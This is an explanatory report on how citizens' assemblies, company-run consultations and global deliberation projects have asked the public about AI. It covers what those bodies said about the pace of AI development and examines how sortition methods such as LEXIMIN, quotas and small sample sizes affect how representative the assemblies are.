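Taiwan's assembly was the largest and had the clearest effect on the law. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of the people who volunteered. They met online for a day in small groups on a Stanford University platform. They discussed information integrity, meaning how to keep online information trustworthy when AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. Fraudulent investment advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements were a particular concern.

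Members favoured making online platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding them liable for losses if they let scams through. Tang has put support for the main measures at more than 85%. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both measures. Scams were already a major political issue, so the government might have proposed something similar without an assembly. Still, a ministry can make much better use of an answer to its own question about a bill it wants to write than of nine general messages that arrive after its law has passed.

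The ministry had previously worked with the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* on a 2023 exercise about government policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Neither exercise is known to have covered the pace of AI development.

Ireland's jury on AI in health care was smaller and had a narrower remit. IPPOSI, an organisation that links patient groups, scientists and industry, convened 24 members of the public in 2024 to consider how health services should use AI. Members could have asked hospitals to wait before adopting a system, but although this would have greatly affected patients in Ireland, it would have had little effect on the companies that train frontier models.

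### What members could say about pace, and what they said

| Assembly | Could members say "slower" or "stop"? | What did they say about speed? |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 (40 members) | Yes, since they chose the issues themselves | AI may be moving too fast for politics, so politicians should act without delay |
| Belgium, 2024 (60) | Yes, since the question was about AI's further development | The EU should decide faster and keep its own AI development rapid |
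| UK People's Panel, 2023 (11) | Apparently yes, under a general remit | No known call to slow down |
| US Public Assembly, 2023 (40) | Only for particular high-risk uses | No known recommendation |
| Taiwan, 2024 (about 450) | Only for matters of information integrity | No known recommendation |
| Ireland's health jury, 2024 (24) | Only for AI in health care | No known recommendation |

These answers seem to contradict the polls, in which majorities of Americans and Britons favoured halting or outlawing work on superhuman AI. The difference may arise because people become less cautious as they learn more. The Belgian and Swiss members left with a better opinion of AI than they arrived with. But the recruited members of Britain's GM debate became more worried, so whether learning more reassures people depends on the technology and on what they hear about it.

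The choice of question probably matters more. The polls asked directly about stopping a specific kind of AI, while the assemblies asked what people thought of AI in general or of its use in one field. Members had only a few days to cover a large subject, so they turned to schools, jobs and scams, which they knew something about. The Swiss and Belgian reports don't name any speaker who argued for a pause. If someone had, members would have had to discuss the idea, even if they then rejected it.

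The Belgian report suggests another reason. Members wrote that if only Europe regulated AI, other powers would keep developing it in ways that conflicted with European values. They also believed Europe was behind. For people in that position, slowing down at home means becoming more dependent on American or Chinese companies. Americans have less reason to worry about that, so we can't infer from the Belgian answer what an American assembly would say, or even what Belgians would say about a pause that applied to everyone.

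All six assemblies also finished before the heads of leading companies publicly called for a slower pace in 2026. A panel that met in early 2024 had little reason to see slowing AI development as a realistic political option. The same 60 Belgians might answer differently now.

For these reasons, the assemblies' silence on a pause is weak evidence that informed citizens are happy with the current speed. The Belgian statement is better evidence because members chose to make it and approved it almost unanimously, though it comes from 60 people who were thinking about Europe's position in a race.

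### Has anyone asked about a pause or superintelligence?

No assembly chosen by lottery in 2025 or 2026 is known to have considered a direct question about pausing AI or banning superintelligence. The most developed plan for one is Landemore and Tang's September 2026 proposal for an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity. The assembly had not met by early December.

An inquiry by Project Save the World, a peace and disarmament group, came fairly close in subject. Beginning in late October 2025, some of the group's members studied the risks of AI for five weeks and then agreed on recommendations by consensus. The first, printed in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), was that protecting the environment should take precedence over the "indiscriminate proliferation" of data centres. The magazine's companion article, *Deliberating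 About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the sessions as an example of how citizens' assemblies work, but accepts that participants would ideally be chosen by lottery. These participants were campaign group members who had signed up to discuss AI risk, so their agreement is very weak evidence of what the public thinks.

In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI, which is easy to mistake for a citizens' assembly. Its 99 participants were people with a professional or organisational interest in the subject, and those who contributed included several of the university's own AI researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics' *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. Their proposals covered skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, according to the University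 of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. They also proposed a standing UK citizens' assembly on AI, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports. The headline refers to this proposed assembly, not to the March event.

France held a much bigger exercise in 2025, but it was an online consultation open to anyone. The results page, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, records 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes, or about three votes per participant. The title means "How can AI improve French people's lives while limiting the risks?" This question presupposes that AI is coming and will be useful, though participants could still propose stopping its development. The sponsors included the French post office, a state investment bank and the organisers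 of a technology trade fair.

An assembly in Brussels may say more about infrastructure. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reported that the regional government was due to bring together about 65 residents in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible and sustainable digital technology. This is the fourth round of the region's citizens' assembly on climate, and its subject includes the energy and raw materials that digital services need. Members could plausibly recommend limits on data centres, which would resemble the American ballot measures more than a decision about frontier models. No report of their recommendations was available in early December.

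### Ireland's proposed national assembly

Ireland may be the next country to hold a national assembly on AI. A committee of the Irish parliament has recommended one, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports that the government had agreed, and no members, date or question had been announced.

The committee can't convene an assembly itself. In Ireland, both houses of parliament normally pass a resolution that sets up the assembly and specifies the questions it must answer. Recent national assemblies have had an independent chair and 99 members chosen by lottery. Parliament considers the assembly's recommendations but can reject them.

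An assembly wouldn't necessarily lead to a public vote either. Ireland's best-known assemblies came before referendums because they dealt with changes to the constitution, which only voters can approve. Most rules on AI need no such change, and the EU already makes many of them. Assembly members could still call for a slower pace, and the Irish government could take that position to Brussels. If parliament wants to know what citizens think about the speed of development, it will have to include that in the terms of reference, because a resolution about how Ireland can make the most of AI would probably produce another list of training schemes and safeguards.

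## What have AI companies and global projects asked the public?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all asked members of the public how an AI model should behave. None is known to have asked whether or how soon to build a more capable one. Each time, company staff decided what to do with the answers, and the changes they are known to have made were small.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered |
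|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | Rules for AI systems |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should deal with users |
| Meta's forum, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should behave |
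| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers a model should give |
| Meta's forum, 2025 | 319 people in the United States | AI wearables, such as smart glasses |

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), suggested questions such as when an assistant may give medical or legal advice and whether a model should identify a person's gender or race from a photograph.

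OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour because it could change a model as participants recommended and compare it with the original. It also encouraged teams to choose questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. Questions about pace fit neither criterion well. Nobody can compare the same AI industry with and without a pause, and "Should OpenAI stop training larger models?" invites a yes or no.

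In the same document, the company wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for now, and it cared more about finding better ways to collect the public's answers than about the answers themselves.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, and ten won. One winner, Collective Dialogues, worked with American participants to draw up guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Yet every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting left them with results they strongly opposed.

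Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the date of a public vote on AI could affect its result. Some found that the people they recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, so online consultations may overstate support for it.

OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to feed public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, has since told Altman that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". Her appeal appears in Gardels's article *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*.

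The new team published its first full study in August 2025. It compared public preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec.

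The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may not come from the Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, two random rankings would match half the time. The company also acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement.

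Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also explained that it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

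### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a set of principles that a second model uses during training to choose between possible answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, let ordinary Americans write one.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample that matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but kept only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

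Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. (The published average of 34 seems to be the number of votes per statement.) Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant or technically impossible.

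To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers first used software to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. The cut-off score was 0.723.

A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller group would score 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and go into the constitution. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would score only 0.57 and stay out, although more than 80% of all participants agreed with it.

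This rule protects the smaller group, but it also filters out the questions that divide people. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty first, and both failed. The rule could easily exclude a question about the pace of AI if the public were divided on it.

The invitation asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, and the moderators rejected as off-topic a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. They would probably have done the same with a demand that Anthropic stop building larger models.

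The finished constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with the company's own, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version relied slightly less on stereotypes, especially about disability. This may be because participants had emphasized accessibility more than Anthropic's staff had.

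Anthropic added one idea from the public exercise to the principles for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. The new principle told the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) credits the exercise for this addition. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

The public had a smaller role in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore writes that a small internal team drafted it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. Anthropic treats this constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

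Within one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. That was more than twice the number who took part in France's online consultation that year. But the interviews included only Claude users, so they left out people who avoid AI because they object to it.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

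Of the company exercises, Meta's forums come closest to a citizens' assembly, because participants question experts and talk to one another. The October 2023 forum was a deliberative poll, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed. It worked as follows, according to Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults from its online panels, about 4,000 in each country.
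2. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer a second survey without joining the discussions.
3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
4. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, participants met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and intervened if anyone was rude. The groups also agreed on questions for experts.
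5. Between the small-group discussions, experts with competing views answered those questions in front of everyone.
6. Both groups took the second survey. In all, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group completed it.

Each country held its own discussions in its own language. The first and second surveys gave these results for the participants:

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot: before | After |
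|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Views of AI improved in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Chang and colleagues write that a majority in every country thought AI had a positive impact, though in the United States only after the event.

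Roughly one participant in ten seems to have tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, which may partly explain the change. Some people may have warmed to AI because they enjoyed using the chatbot, whatever they thought of the arguments. Belgium's panel, which began with demonstrations of AI applications, also ended with a better opinion of the technology.

Participants became more critical of chatbots on some questions and less critical on others. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. But agreement that chatbots will stop students from thinking critically fell by 7.1 points in Brazil and 0.7 points in the United States. In Germany, the share who thought chatbots would make people less lonely rose from 31.3% to 38.9%.

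Several of the proposals concerned privacy and relationships with chatbots. After deliberating, most participants thought a chatbot should be able to use past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could be humanlike, provided people were informed. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinion on some questions moved by as much as 20.5%. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the company's teams were reviewing the findings and could use them to plan future work, but she did not commit Meta to any particular change.

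Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to each country's whole population is doubtful, even though they weighted the answers to match the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Only 39% of the people invited took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed their second survey, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in them than most. Nearly 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the event. Four months later, the Pew Research Center found that just 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

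Meta continued the series in 2024 with a forum on how AI agents should offer proactive, personalised help and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Landemore puts attendance at more than 1,000, but Meta counted 887. The 2025 forum was about wearable AI, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June.

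The project Rose worked on at Meta has grown into a consortium that asks people around the world how companies should design AI (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). Cohere, Oracle and PayPal were among the first to join, for a forum on AI agents. A consortium makes it harder for a single company to steer the discussion towards its own products, but all the members still sell or use AI. It would also be an odd place to ask about the pace of AI development, since PayPal, for example, has no frontier model that it could develop more slowly.

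### The questions companies left out

Participants could reject some uses of AI altogether. Meta's forum asked whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots, and OpenAI invited its grant teams to ask when, if ever, an assistant should offer emotional support. Rejecting both uses would have restricted what finished models may do, but the companies could still have trained new ones on schedule.

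AI companies and global projects came closest to asking the public about the pace of development in 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project, in partnership with OpenAI, asked about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI concerned them most. The exercise was one of a series that the Project called alignment assemblies. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) described the partnership as a pilot for public input to AI. Participants could express fears about the technology as a whole, but ranking risks doesn't show what people want done about them. Two people who both worry most about losing control of AI might disagree completely about a pause, because one expects it to give safety researchers more time and the other expects it to let China take the lead.

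Companies have an understandable reason to avoid the subject. A company that promised to follow the public's answer might have to stop while its rivals carried on, a problem that employees of the leading labs described in their 2026 letter. This explains why OpenAI would not put an industry-wide pause to a vote.

No company has asked the public about its own schedule. When Anthropic and OpenAI held back training in autumn 2026, each could have asked a few hundred randomly selected people how long to wait or what evidence should end the delay. OpenAI may not have had time during a security emergency, but Anthropic was not responding to one.

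Commercial interest is another likely reason. Opinion polls suggest that many people would ask for caution, and a company that paid for a consultation and got that answer would have to follow it or explain publicly why not. Asking how friendly a chatbot should be is much safer, because the company can act on almost any answer and still sell its product.

Landemore nevertheless thinks that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global discussion. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and no government has ever been able to hold a two-way conversation with so many people. She wants the companies to use their models to ask people what the technology should never be allowed to do and who should govern it.

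A consultation with this reach would be fast but not necessarily fair, because the company would choose the wording, hear only from its users, and have its own model summarise what they said. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. Landemore reports that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and tended to understate the differences between societies. She therefore sees AI-run consultation as a first draft, to be followed by discussions among people. If the question is about the pace of AI development, every company involved also has money at stake in the answer.

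### Cross-border projects

Independent organisations have more freedom to ask about pace, but nobody has to act on what they find.

The Collective Intelligence Project has run its Global Dialogues since 2024. Each round is an online survey of roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries, who answer set questions, write replies in their own words and vote on one another's replies. The results are therefore closer to a poll than to an assembly's recommendations. Subjects have included trust in AI and emotional relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions on AI can change quickly. Because the survey is regular, it could repeat one question about pace and show whether support for slowing down lasts.

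The Global Citizens' Assembly is more ambitious. Its backers, including the governments of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, launched it as a permanent institution in New York in September 2024, alongside a United Nations summit. Its first subject was climate change, ahead of the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. Its organisers planned for it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025). That paper was written in March 2025, when the AI assembly had yet to be designed, so it is not evidence that the sessions took place.

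Both writers have a stake in the assembly. Patel directs it, and Wilson runs Iswe, an organisation helping to set it up. They argue that national regulation mostly responds to harm after it happens, while the companies and governments that control AI operate globally and compete with one another. If the assembly discusses that competition, its members will have good reason to discuss the pace of AI development too.

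A global assembly could also address the Belgian panel's worry about Europe falling behind, because people from every region could consider a slowdown that applied to all of them. Governments could still ignore the assembly's conclusions, which may be why the first step in the options paper behind the AI plan is "institutional docking", or connecting the assembly to an institution that can use them.

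The United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a yearly meeting for governments and others, and the first took place in Geneva in July 2026. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the Dialogue to include local assemblies and global citizen deliberation. The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the 2023 People's Panel in Britain. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

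The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting and on 31 July published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The campaign has held events, but as of mid-September the citizens' track was still a proposal, and its organisers were still working out how the local assemblies would run.

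Local assemblies of this kind could reach people online panels miss. OpenAI's grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access, and a team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler found that speech-recognition software worked poorly with languages such as Tagalog. But if each community chooses its own questions, the answers will be hard to combine into a position on anything as specific as a limit on training. The organisers would need to ask every assembly at least one common question, and they have not announced one about pace.

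## How representative are citizens' assemblies?

A citizens' assembly usually resembles the population in the few traits its organisers control, such as age, sex, region and education. It can differ in other traits, such as trust in politicians and opinions on the topic. Most people who are invited decline, and a typical assembly is so small that chance alone can shift its balance of opinion by 15 percentage points.

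### Two lotteries

Organisers normally choose members in two stages. They first write to thousands of randomly selected people or households and ask who is willing to attend. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and report traits such as age and education. Organisers then hold a second lottery within the pool, with quotas for each trait. In a 40-member assembly, for example, between 19 and 21 members might have to be women.

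The first stage depends on what records a country keeps. Switzerland's statistics office could supply addresses for the whole French-speaking region. German municipalities keep their own population registers, so organisers must first decide which municipalities to contact. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of choosing them with data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. Even good official lists can miss immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements.

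Organisers need quotas because the people who volunteer are not a cross-section of those invited. Of the 177 volunteers for the Swiss AI assembly, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The organisers reduced the share to 37.5% in the final group, according to the EPFL AI Center. Seats therefore went to 15 of the roughly 87 graduates who volunteered (about 17%) and 25 of the roughly 90 other volunteers (about 28%).

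### How LEXIMIN shares out the chances

An equal chance of selection for everyone is one of the main arguments for choosing people by lottery, but quotas usually make this impossible. How unequal the chances become depends on the algorithm that runs the second lottery. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) compared a widely used older algorithm with their own, LEXIMIN.

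The older algorithm filled seats one at a time, drawing at random from volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. This usually produced an assembly that met the quotas, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. In one real case, 825 people volunteered for 75 seats, so the average chance was 9.1%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less.

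LEXIMIN finds a set of possible assemblies that meet the quotas and gives each a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one assembly using these probabilities. In the case with 825 volunteers, it raised the lowest chance to 2.4%.

Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the difference with five volunteers and three seats. The quotas require exactly two young members and one older member, with at least one man and one woman. Only five combinations qualify. The last column shows what would happen if each of the five were equally likely:

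| Volunteer | Older algorithm | LEXIMIN | Five combinations equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, young woman | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Ciara, young woman | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Dan, young man | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| Bob, older man | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Ella, older woman | 33% | 50% | 40% |

(The published example gives Dan 50% under the older algorithm, but the probabilities of the combinations that include him add up to 83%.)

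Ella can serve only with Dan, because a group of Ella, Alice and Ciara would have no man. Bob can serve with any two of the young volunteers. LEXIMIN offsets Ella's disadvantage by making the combinations that include her more likely. Every valid assembly has exactly one older member, so raising her chance above 50% would push Bob's below it.

Across ten real assemblies, LEXIMIN gave the volunteer least likely to be selected between 26% and 65% of the average chance of selection. In nine of the ten, the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer almost no chance. These people tended to have several traits common among volunteers. The assemblies still met every quota, so their composition would not have revealed the problem.

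LEXIMIN raises low chances without limiting high ones, so a volunteer can gain by falsely claiming a trait that few others in the pool have, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. It also chooses among relatively few possible assemblies, which can tie some volunteers' chances closely together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm that instead makes every valid assembly equally likely. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The last column of the table shows this kind of lottery. Ella's chance falls to 40%, so the most random lottery is not always the most equal one. A second version of the algorithm keeps individual chances close to a chosen target and randomises everything else.

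Organisers can also let volunteers check the lottery. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted LEXIMIN's result into a numbered list of 1,000 possible groups and drew the three digits of the winning number live. A volunteer who appeared in 47 of the groups could see that her chance was 4.7%.

### What 40 people can show

A fair lottery can still produce an unrepresentative group, especially a small one. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found that the median mini-public in an OECD database had 40 members.

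If organisers could draw members at random from the population and everyone accepted, the margin of error would follow the formula for opinion polls. For an evenly divided public, it is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) at 95% confidence, where n is the number of members. A random draw could also miss a group completely. If the group makes up 10% of the population, each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that a 40-member assembly includes nobody from the group is 0.9 to the power of 40, or 1.5%.

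| Members | An assembly of this size | Margin of error | Chance of no member from a 10% group | Chance of no member from a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | UK People's Panel on AI | 30 points | 31% | 90% |
| 40 | Swiss and US assemblies on AI | 15 points | 1.5% | 67% |
| 99 | Recent Irish national assemblies | 10 points | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 450 | Taiwan's online assembly | 5 points | Practically zero | 1% |

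If 60% of a country wanted a pause in frontier AI development, a random group of 40 would have about a 13% chance of starting without a majority for it, and a group of 11 would have about a 25% chance. A small assembly is more likely to reflect the majority view when opinion is lopsided, because a 15-point sampling error would still leave an 80% majority at 65%.

### What quotas repair

Quotas leave much less to chance for the traits they cover. If the rules reserve four of 40 seats for a group that makes up 10% of the population, the assembly will include members of that group, as long as enough of them volunteer.

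Quotas do less to make an assembly's balance of opinion representative, because they help only to the extent that the traits they cover predict what people think. If age, sex, region and education together explained a tenth of the variation in views on AI, perfect quotas for them would reduce the margin of error for 40 people only from about 15.5 points to 14.7, since the other nine tenths would still be left to chance.

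Quotas for single traits don't guarantee the right combinations. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that an assembly can have the correct share of women and of young people but too few young women. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible. Spada and Peixoto give the example of four traits with five categories each, plus two genders, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations. An assembly would need at least that many members to have one of each.

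When an assembly considers a disputed question, the most useful quota may be one based on opinions about that question. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports that organisers rarely set one. The Swiss organisers knew what their volunteers thought of AI but balanced the group by general political leaning. A group balanced between left and right can still have too many AI enthusiasts.

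### Who accepts the invitation

In the OECD database, the median acceptance rate for invitations was 4% across 343 cases, and nine in ten cases had a rate below 11%. The figures are only roughly comparable because organisers count acceptance differently. For Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit, 55% of the 5,000 people contacted expressed interest, but 23% agreed to join the pool. Some people also drop out later. Germann reports that 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and that 70% of the people then selected turned up.

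The AI assemblies were not exceptional. About 7% of the people invited to the Belgian panel accepted, as did 2.5% in French-speaking Switzerland.

A low acceptance rate does not by itself make an assembly biased. If people refused for random reasons, the volunteers would still resemble everyone else. But studies of mini-publics often find too many highly educated people, older people and men, and there are probably differences that organisers don't record. Spada and Peixoto cite research that identified six reasons for refusing:

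- concentrating on private life
- feeling unable to contribute to politics
- disliking public meetings
- having other commitments
- feeling alienated from politics
- doubting that the assembly would have any effect

Quotas for age and education can't fully correct for differences in confidence, interest in politics or trust in it. Members of the Swiss AI assembly, for example, voted regularly in referendums and elections. Replacing a non-voter who refuses with a frequent voter of the same age, sex and education satisfies the quotas but leaves the assembly with fewer non-voters.

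The subject can put people off too. The Swiss organisers thought that some people had ignored the questionnaire because they didn't feel familiar enough with AI. People with strongly right-wing views made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group (three people), so the organisers only partly corrected the shortfall. The final report does not compare the volunteers' opinions of AI with those of the other respondents, which would matter more for a vote on AI.

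A better study would also follow the volunteers who were not chosen. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with unselected volunteers and a sample of the population. Differences between the volunteers and the population come from self-selection, while those that appear later between members and unselected volunteers come mainly from taking part. The study found that taking part substantially improved members' factual knowledge. The same design could show whether the Swiss and Belgian members became more favourable to AI because of the sessions or because opinion was changing everywhere.

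Bias in an assembly's membership also affects whether outsiders accept its conclusions. Germann asked 1,308 Irish adults to judge a fictional decision on a universal basic income, which always went against the respondent's own view. Respondents considered the decision fairer if parliament had first consulted a mini-public that mirrored the population. This gain in perceived fairness fell by about half if people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points.

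An assembly of 40 could easily differ from the population by 5 percentage points by chance. But Germann told respondents the exact size of the bias, which the public rarely hears. People might object more often if assemblies had real power and their opponents had a reason to publicise the numbers.

### Payment, childcare and a better letter

Payment and childcare most directly address one of the six reasons for refusing: other commitments. They can make it possible for people to attend who would otherwise lose a day's wages or have no one to look after their children. They probably do much less for people who distrust politicians or hate speaking in public. The Belgian AI panel paid its members and lost only three of 60, but it had no unpaid group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the payment helped.

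Austria's wealth assembly paid its members far more than governments usually could. In *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025), one of the assembly's researchers questions whether the usual payments are fair or do enough for inclusion. He also suggests the cheaper approach of emphasising different aspects of an assembly when inviting different groups.

The wording of an invitation can affect who applies. In *Representative Personalities?* (2024), Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues varied the invitation letters for another Austrian assembly. The standard letter attracted people who differed from the population in how far they felt in control of their own lives. A letter that stressed the importance of each person's voice drew more applicants and reduced this difference.

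Recruiters can also visit people who ignore the letters. The German consultancy ifok, which does this, collected more than 800 refusals and concluded in *Overcoming hurdles to participation* that many people refused because of needs it could meet. The company sells this service, so its account may be optimistic, but home visits at least reach people who never open official post.

Compulsory service would do the most to make assemblies representative, but it wouldn't guarantee a cross-section of the public. Spada and Peixoto note that American juries still often have too many white, older and educated members, even though jury service is mandatory.

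### Who chooses the speakers and the question

Even a perfectly representative assembly would learn about the subject mainly from people the organisers had chosen. In *Citizens' assemblies*, Elstub and Khoban list this among six major criticisms, as the complaint that organisers manipulate assemblies too much and members have little control over the agenda.

The Swiss AI assembly shows how much influence the choice of speakers can have. The named speakers were an EPFL professor, who introduced the subject, Olga Baranova of the digital-policy group CH++, and two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. Members rated the organisers' neutrality highly, but they could judge only whether the speakers they heard seemed fair, not which arguments were missing.

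The political scientist James Druckman tested the effect of framing more directly in an experiment published in 2004. People faced the same choice, described either as a gain or as a loss. The wording had much less influence on those who first discussed the choice in a group where others had seen the opposite wording. This is encouraging for deliberation, but everyone in an assembly normally receives the same wording.

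Organisers can reduce the problem by letting opposing sides vet the briefing and nominate speakers, as was partly done in Meta's deliberative polls. Members can also request speakers. To measure how much the organisers' choices matter, researchers would have to run several assemblies at once, assign people to them at random, and vary the speakers or the question.

### A lottery for the whole world

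A global assembly faces all these difficulties and has no list of people to invite. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change therefore drew locations by lottery, with densely populated areas more likely to come up, and local organisations then looked for candidates nearby. A second lottery chose 100 members from among them. Spada and Peixoto describe the method as using satellite imagery to distribute invitations at random.

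This reaches people who aren't on any register. But it gives local recruiters a lot of discretion, since they decide which doors to knock on and whom to stop in the street. They may find it easier to approach people they already know, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have done so.

In a global assembly of 100 members, each member would represent about 80 million people. A country with 1% of the world's population, roughly that of Germany, would have a 37% chance of getting no seat in a simple random draw. The United States would get about four seats, although it is home to most frontier AI companies. This distribution is fair to the world's population but may not persuade the governments that would have to carry out the assembly's recommendations.

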